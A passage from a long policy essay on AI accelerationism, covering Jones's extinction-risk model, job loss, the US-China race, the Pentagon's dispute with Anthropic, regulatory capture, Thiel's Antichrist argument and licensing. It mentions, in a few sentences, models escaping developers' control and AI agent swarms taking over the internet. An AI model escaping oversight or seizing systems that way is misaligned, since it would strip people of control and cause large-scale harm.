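- c is how much a person consumes in a year, with today's American average set to 1.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption stops mattering as people get richer. A higher γ means that it stops mattering sooner.
- ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero.

Jones uses this to compare the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. Americans implicitly value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is roughly 6. He then supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but also brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, a figure he calls "completely made up". Running the AI for another year is worthwhile because it raises consumption by 10 percent, while the expected loss is 1 percent of 6 years' consumption, or 6 percent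 of a year's. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches 10.

When they reach that point depends almost entirely on γ. If γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that people should carry on for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, because the loss from that risk is 12 percent and the gain is still 10 percent.

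The difference arises because, with γ at 2, a year of life today scores 6 on Jones's scale and no amount of money can raise the score above 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, and few people would risk their lives for that.

A second version of the model calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. The last column shows the results if AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

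| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, longer life justifies far more risk than greater wealth does, because each additional dollar is worth less than the last, while additional years keep their value. Andreessen's manifesto is mostly about abundance, but if Jones is right, its few lines on medicine are the better argument. The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, since they gain less from another dollar. Yet the loudest advocates of speed are some of the richest people in the world. In the model, that makes sense only if extra money loses value unusually slowly for them (a low γ) or if they think, as Andreessen does, that the danger is imaginary.

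Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden added that option in an extension of the paper, also called *The AI Dilemma*, and a correction from August 2025 shows that some pauses are worthwhile. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the danger was justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. In the United States, 1 percent of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year.

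### Can jobs run out?

Growth makes everyone richer only if everyone gets a share of it, and most people's share comes from a job. Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He accuses people who disagree of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the difference on other things, and companies hire people to make those things. He adds that wages rise because workers with better tools produce more.

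Other a16z partners still make this argument. In May 2026 David George called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", Fortune (2026) reported. Ben Horowitz has argued that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without mass unemployment.

American unemployment has stayed low by historical standards since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which so far supports the accelerationists' case. But it is hard to tell how many jobs AI has already eliminated, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and nobody counts the people it decided not to hire.

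A few years of low unemployment is weak evidence for "never", because until recently AI could not do most jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5 percent of the projects, and newer agents have done better. Employers also tend to take years to reorganise around a new technology, so most of its effect on jobs comes late.

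The theory also has a gap. The lump-of-labour fallacy is a real mistake, but correcting it shows only that there will always be more work to do, not that people will do it. American farms produced more food than ever after tractors arrived, but they had no new work for the horses that tractors replaced.

Andreessen answers with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. The principle is sound, but it shows that people can find work without showing that they will earn a decent wage. If a machine can do everything a worker does for $2 an hour, the worker can still find a job as long as he accepts $2 an hour. He would earn more if chips or electricity were scarce, because companies would then save their machines for the most valuable tasks and pay people to do the rest. Future wages may therefore depend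 on how scarce computing power remains, which Andreessen doesn't discuss. He wants intelligence and energy to become "too cheap to meter", which is the worst case for wages.

He does consider the possibility that machines replace all existing human labour. He writes that prices would fall to almost nothing and that entrepreneurs would invent new industries and employ "as many people and AI as they could", but he doesn't explain why they would still hire people.

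Low prices would help. Andreessen is right that companies get richest by selling to everybody, as carmakers and phone makers did. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. But that estimate comes from an economy in which most customers earned wages. If many people lost their wages, they would need some other income to buy even very cheap goods, and land for housing wouldn't become cheap. Andreessen says that markets can pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

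### Would abundance make people weak?

Andreessen's worry about people becoming zoo animals is close to that of N. S. Lyons, one of his sharpest critics on the right. Besides his point that believers in limitless progress have nothing to conserve, Lyons argues in The Upheaval that such progress would defeat Andreessen's own purpose. In the manifesto, Andreessen names as an enemy Friedrich Nietzsche's "Last Man", a comfortable, incurious creature who avoids all risk and thinks he has discovered happiness. Lyons argues that people who were once vigorous became like that because their machines made life easy. In his view, hardship produces strength, and total abundance would produce the helpless humans of the film *WALL-E*, who float about in chairs while robots look after them. He also thinks that expanding across the galaxy for its own sake is a kind of nihilism.

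Andreessen's admirers have mostly not answered this criticism, but his manifesto contains a partial reply. Andreessen calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy" and writes that abundance "opens the space for religion, for politics" and for choices about how to live. (Lyons is wrong that the manifesto never mentions religion.) On this view, technology gives people the means to live well, and they decide for themselves what to do with it. Andreessen also writes that people get more satisfaction from building things and getting better at it than from wealth or fame, so they might still want to work even if they no longer had to.

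A defender could add that Lyons overrates the benefits of hardship. For most of history it stunted children's growth and killed many of them before age five, and the survivors were not obviously nobler than people today. Rich people who could be idle still run marathons and start companies. As for what is left to conserve, parents who no longer fear losing a child or a home might find it easier to keep up a church or look after an elderly relative.

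The reply is weaker on conserving things. Andreessen says technology leaves people free to choose how to live, but new technology also changes what they can choose. People who want to live in a town where neighbours know one another can't do so if their neighbours stay home talking to chatbots. He admits in the manifesto that machines take some decisions away from people, and says only that the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it.

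Andreessen and Lyons disagree less about passivity than they seem to. Both think that people need to struggle at something and that idleness would degrade them. Andreessen expects work to provide the struggle, which is why he is so sure that jobs cannot run out. If he is right about jobs, most people will still have to work, and Lyons's fear looks exaggerated. But if machines do nearly everything, people will get the abundance Andreessen promised without the work he expected to keep them from becoming Last Men.

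## Does rivalry with China require building AI as fast as possible?

Andreessen and many other accelerationists think it matters enormously which country builds advanced AI first, although the cures and wealth he expects from it would probably spread eventually regardless. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay in which he calls a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement to tell the new president that America had to win "the AI War".

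Their argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting military and economic power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Regulation slows the leader more than the follower.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than anything that goes wrong because America hurried.

If all four are true, the United States should build AI as fast as it can, with few rules. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples of senior officials who reason like this in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind, including Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the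 Senate.

### Karp and Zamiska's nationalist version

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's Alex Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley has forgotten its origins in military research. They complain that its best engineers now work on photo-sharing and advertising, and they criticise the Google employees who pushed their company to drop a Pentagon contract in 2018. They believe engineers have a duty to help defend the country, and they want a new Manhattan Project to keep the best battlefield AI in American and allied hands.

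Unlike Andreessen, Karp and Zamiska want technology companies to serve the state. Their argument supports speed only for some kinds of AI, since a better shopping assistant would not help deter China. An essay that Renn quotes in *The Elite That Built America* finds a precedent for their complaint in the decades before the Civil War, when the richest Americans also distrusted nationalism and executive power. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in The New Atlantis, the conservative writer John Ehrett likes the idea of using technology for national goals but calls the book self-serving. Palantir sells software to the military, so it would profit from the partnership its executives recommend.

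### How close is China?

When David Sacks warned against overregulation in June 2026, he estimated America's lead over China at six to nine months, Moriarty reported. Most independent estimates are similar. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by that spring, was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a two-month gap. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right answers. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's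 model scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44 and 78 percent.

The estimate looked out of date in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But a week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was behind in a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5.

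By October Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, put America's lead over China at about six months (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the lead might grow to nine. In 2025, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found most experts saying "at most six to nine months". China is therefore close, but the lead has been surprisingly steady. Trump's deregulation has not visibly widened it since 2025, though too much else has changed to isolate the policy's effect.

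### What would winning mean?

Ehrett objects that the AI race has "no clear condition for what counts as a win", whereas the space race ended with the Moon landing. Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's plan for winning the race, largely concedes the point in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*. He compares the United States and China to ships sailing towards a place neither can picture, though he thinks it is probably better to arrive first.

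Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, suspects that Republicans share the goal of "winning" without agreeing on what it means. It could mean reaching superintelligence first or keeping a military edge. It could also mean getting most of the world to use American chips and models, which the consulting firm American Global Strategies (2026) recommends. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, adds a contest over whose values AI will carry, and a country could win some of these contests while losing others.

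It is also doubtful that a lead would last. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks too fast for that. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a rival four months later. Customers can also switch between AI models easily, so being first does not lock them in. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted decades, but those depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy.

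The exception might be AI that improves itself. If each generation of AI helped to build the next, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns on research usually diminish. They add that electricity may become the bottleneck, and China builds power plants faster than America does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of self-improvement have arguably begun, which would make the first premise much stronger. But people would also have the least time to make an AI safe if it improved itself within months. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object to racing mainly because the assumptions that make victory so valuable also make the race very dangerous.

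### Does regulation slow the leader?

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of regulation in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He starts from an estimate that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. California's and New York's safety laws mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He puts the cost of complying at about 1 percent of a training run, and perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of proposals. This would reduce America's advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times, which by his conversion is a delay of three to six days.

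Alexander's figures are rough, and staff at AI companies told him that most of the burden of regulation would come from delay and complexity. A law that made companies wait three months before each release would use up a large part of a seven-month lead. Alexander also thinks that rules on the *use* of AI can do real harm, and cites a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and small firms to assess their AI tools for discrimination every year. China hopes to win by using AI in factories and services, so rules of that kind affect the contest more than safety tests at a few rich companies do.

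China regulates AI too. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese rules probably delay products for the public but not frontier research. Slower AI development in America might also slow it in China. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that Chinese developers depend partly on American models and smuggled American chips. They think the important question is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down, which nobody has measured.

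### Selling chips and copying models

Accelerationists disagree most sharply about the chip sales to China that Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang support. Supporters argue that Chinese companies will have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones, and that America wins when the world depends on its technology. China hawks who otherwise like AI think this is absurd. Dmitry Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator told Congress that the sales were like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race", as AEI reported.

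Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without chip smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to ten times, and large legal sales would cut it to about two. By the same conversion as before, falling from ten to two would set America back 8 to 17 months, more than its whole measured lead. The projections date from 2025, before Trump agreed in December of that year to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Smuggling remains a problem, and PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) that Huang now believes it is happening.

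Sacks's position is consistent if winning means selling American technology everywhere. But it is hard to reconcile with his warning that regulation could erase America's lead of six to nine months, because chip sales threaten that lead far more than current safety laws do.

Chinese developers can also catch up through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but American companies'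 terms forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an American official who thought distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people who knew the Chinese companies called it one of several reasons.

If the official is right, building faster gives competitors a better model to copy, and protecting the models would do more to maintain the lead. Because of the rivalry with China, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, asked Congress to regulate frontier AI companies by setting security standards for them.

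### How a race can leave both countries worse off

The fourth premise compares two dangers, and a simple model helps show when haste is worth it. Suppose each country can either race or be careful. Winning safely is worth 100 points, and a safe win by the rival is worth 0. A country that races alone always wins. If both race or both are careful, each has an even chance. If either country races, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bases that figure on expert surveys. The table gives the average result for the United States, and China's results mirror it.

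| United States | China | If a catastrophe costs 100 | If a catastrophe costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Careful | 70 | 10 |
| Careful | Races | −15 | −75 |
| Races | Races | 27.5 | −32.5 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is set at 100, America does better by racing, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 27.5 instead of the 50 it would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as one. But its security formula includes only a country's own AI capability and its rival's, with no term for losing control of AI, so racing is bound to score higher.

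If a catastrophe is a loss of 500 in the table's model, racing still makes sense if China races, but not if China is careful. Each country would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. This is true in the model once the loss exceeds about 233. Katzke and Futerman think this situation describes superintelligence better.

Both columns assume that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. If the second country's racing doubled the risk to 30 percent, mutual racing in the right-hand column would score −115, and America should be careful even if China raced. A country with a big lead would also have more reason to be careful, because it might win anyway. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to cut corners is greatest when the two countries are nearly level.

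Racing could still be right, but only if China would race whatever America did, American haste added little to the danger, and winning brought an advantage that China could not soon copy. The left-hand column applies to people who fear Chinese dominance almost as much as losing control of AI, and that fear is reasonable. Anthropic, which takes AI risk seriously, also wants America to stay ahead. It warns that if China led, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and the best models would allow "automated repression at scale". It proposes tighter limits on China's access to chips.

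The evidence that China is set on racing to superintelligence is mixed. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as aiming to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence, but they fear that an American sprint could change that. However, the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The model also leaves out war, although a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon might attack first.

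### The talks between Trump and Xi

A prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape when the players can talk and check on each other, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda at a summit in Beijing in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The AI race America can actually win* (2026). After another meeting in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

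They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

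None of these steps limits what either country may build, and neither government has announced a way to check on the other. The steps are weak evidence that China would keep to a pause, but they count against the claim that China will never discuss one.

### When the state and a company disagree

Karp and Zamiska ask technology companies to serve the national interest, but assume that companies and the government will mostly agree on what that interest is. Ehrett points out that governments can keep redefining it, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

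Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military under contracts that banned their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to reconstruct what happened next. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

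The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and that an unelected supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) defends the designation because Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with essential missions. But the Pentagon could have simply bought another company's model. The designation instead put control ahead of speed, because it also restricts what the Pentagon's contractors may use and shuts one of America's best models out of military work during what officials call a race.

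On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The previous month, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since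 2018.

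## Why do they think AI regulation is more dangerous than AI?

Accelerationists think that regulation would do harm even if China were not a rival. They give three reasons: big AI companies will shape the rules to keep out competitors, fear of AI could lead people to accept a global tyranny, and voluntary safety checks will turn into a requirement to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

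### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain why some American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted them because they sold more illegal liquor when the shops were shut.

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen applied the idea to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive about how laws get made. His example is banking reform after the 2008 crash, when campaigners wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and he writes that the same banks are now much larger.

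A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money, because many rules cost a small company about as much as a large one. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $7 billion loses 0.14 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million loses half. Banking is a mixed example, though, since the big banks had been growing by merger for decades before 2010 and lobbied against much of the Act. The theory also cannot establish whether the Baptists are right, because alcohol damages the liver whether or not anyone profits from a ban.

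### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of AI, which he called "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

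Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He defended the company's support for SB 53, the Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. He wrote that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He would have preferred a single federal standard but thought Congress was too slow. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

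The exemption is a good answer, though Amodei slightly overstates it. Smaller developers that train very large models still have to publish a short report on each one and tell the state about serious incidents, but few start-ups train models that large. The point about customers is weaker. Regulatory capture would hurt start-ups that train competing models, but most start-ups that buy from Anthropic build products on its models, so Anthropic could value their business and still want to keep competitors out.

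### How could anyone tell capture from concern?

A cynical company and a frightened one would both call for regulation, so the call is weak evidence of a company's motives. Better evidence comes from what companies do when safety and profit conflict, and from what people said before they had a business to protect.

Amodei did not invent his worry about AI to sell a product, although a sincere worry can still become convenient later. He was working on AI's dangers by 2016, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Anthropic did not exist until 2021.

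Amodei's more recent proposals are harder to interpret. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of every model above a certain size and for government power to block releases. These rules would bind Anthropic before almost any other company, but they would also apply to any newcomer that caught up.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators,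 as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are normally understood to be asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company then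 promised to revise the draft.

The draft is good evidence that commercial interests affect what Anthropic asks for. But it doesn't fit well with Sacks's charge that the company was frightening people into strict rules that would crush start-ups, because the draft would have made it harder for the government to stop anybody's model, including a start-up's. This is closer to ordinary corporate lobbying for lenient rules, which a16z does too.

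Sacks sometimes makes his theory impossible to test. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). If even resigning in protest is marketing, it is hard to think of anything an Anthropic employee could do that would count as sincere.

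Motive may also matter less than either man thinks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Amodei means what he writes, but still objects to letting the industry police itself. The risk of capture is a reason to look closely at who a rule exempts, who pays the evaluators and who can overrule them. Some companies also benefit from having no rule at all, and their investors lobby for that.

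### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel objects to AI regulation on religious as well as political grounds. He set out his objection in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, and then in four private lectures in San Francisco that September and October. *The Guardian* and the *Washington Post* obtained recordings of the lectures.

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who deceives and rules the world shortly before its end. Armageddon is the final battle, and Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe that could end civilisation, such as a nuclear war. The *katechon*, Greek for "that which restrains", comes from St Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, where an unnamed force holds the Antichrist back until the appointed time. Many early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. In the twentieth century Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined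 the Nazi party, turned the katechon into a political idea about the powers that keep history from ending.

Thiel notes that older stories about the Antichrist rarely explain how one man gets the whole world to obey him. His answer is that the Antichrist would talk about Armageddon all the time, and people who feared extinction would let him regulate science and eventually everything else. Thiel often cites Paul's warning that destruction comes just when people are promising "peace and safety". He argues that a few centuries ago people might have expected the Antichrist to be an evil scientist, but today he would be someone who wants to stop science. In his lectures, Thiel gave as examples of the type the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone.

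The argument also works without the theology. If one reckless laboratory anywhere could destroy humanity, controls would have to cover every large computer in the world, and only something like a world government could enforce them. Bad governments have often fallen because a foreign rival defeated or outcompeted them, and people could sometimes escape abroad. A world government would have no foreign rival, and its people would have nowhere to go, so if it became a tyranny, it might be permanent.

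Thiel is responding to arguments that people have actually made. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom suggested that if some future invention let small groups cause mass destruction, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He was describing what survival would require, and he acknowledged the danger of despotism. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training large models. Even Amodei, who is much more moderate, shares some of Thiel's fear and wants any power to block models to include protection against political favouritism.

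### Does it tell against modest rules?

Very little of this argument applies to a law like SB 53, because a state can make five or ten companies publish their safety policies without controlling the world's computers. To connect the two, Thiel needs a slippery-slope argument: national rules would fail because foreign developers ignored them, and each failure would create pressure for a higher authority. This concern has some basis. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then moving to coordination among democracies, and finally to coordination with authoritarian governments.

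But fear of nuclear catastrophe produced international rules that stopped far short of tyranny. After Hiroshima, many scientists said the choice was "one world or none", and in 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and countries ended up with treaties, inspections and export controls. Avoiding nuclear war also took luck, since there were several near misses, but eighty years later there is still no world government. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would likewise leave two rival governments in place, each able to withdraw.

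Thiel also misdescribes some of his opponents. Malo Bourgon, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from using intelligence to develop technology, and that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance. Bourgon may be wrong about AI, but he does not want to stop all science.

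The argument is awkward for Thiel himself. Douthat asked him whether the Antichrist would find the tools he has invested in, such as Palantir's, useful. Thiel answered that he didn't think that was what he was doing. In the lectures he called America the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because it is the country best placed either to resist a world state or to build one. His theory therefore gives little guidance on which American policies to oppose.

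Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better case than he does against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two computer scientists expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and argue that drastic interventions against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. A disclosure law reduces uncertainty at fairly low cost.

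### From voluntary checks to licences

Under a licensing system, a company cannot release a product until an official approves it. Few American politicians have explicitly proposed one for AI, but accelerationists expect it to arrive gradually. They predict that companies will first agree to voluntary tests. Officials will come to expect the tests, and a company that refuses will look reckless. Congress will then make the tests compulsory, which will give whoever runs them the power to block a release. This fear became important in practice in May 2026, when Trump postponed an executive order on AI.

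Part of what accelerationists warn about has already happened. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House, and in 2024 more companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California made publication compulsory in 2025. Amodei backed only transparency laws that year, but by the following June he wanted aircraft-style rules, including a power to block releases. Accelerationists can cite strong evidence from Amodei himself, who in November described Anthropic's latest voluntary measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

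Rules can get stricter without getting worse, however. Amodei writes that he changed his mind because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned out to pose serious cybersecurity risks. If he is right about the risks, it was sensible to collect evidence before asking for binding rules. Disclosure requirements also don't always expand into other kinds of control. Since 1933, American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish detailed information about themselves, but federal regulators still don't decide whether the shares are a good investment.

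A licence requires the company to show that its product is safe enough, whereas Anthropic's leaked draft would require the government to show that a model was an imminent danger. Calling both "licensing" hides the main choice lawmakers face, which is whether the company or the government should have the burden of proof.

### Sacks's alternative

Sacks described his alternative in response to Amodei's September 2026 essay. Amodei had called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support, because the law makes them difficult. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal.

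Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking the government for anything. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, the simplest option was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue over injuries from defective products. He questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named.

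Sacks supports some AI rules. In a Bloomberg interview summarised in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he backed transparency and auditing standards as long as the auditors had no ties to the AI companies. He also agreed with Lina Khan, Biden's chief competition regulator, that developers should face lawsuits over unsafe models. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, sided with him. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and investors at a San Francisco technology conference in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

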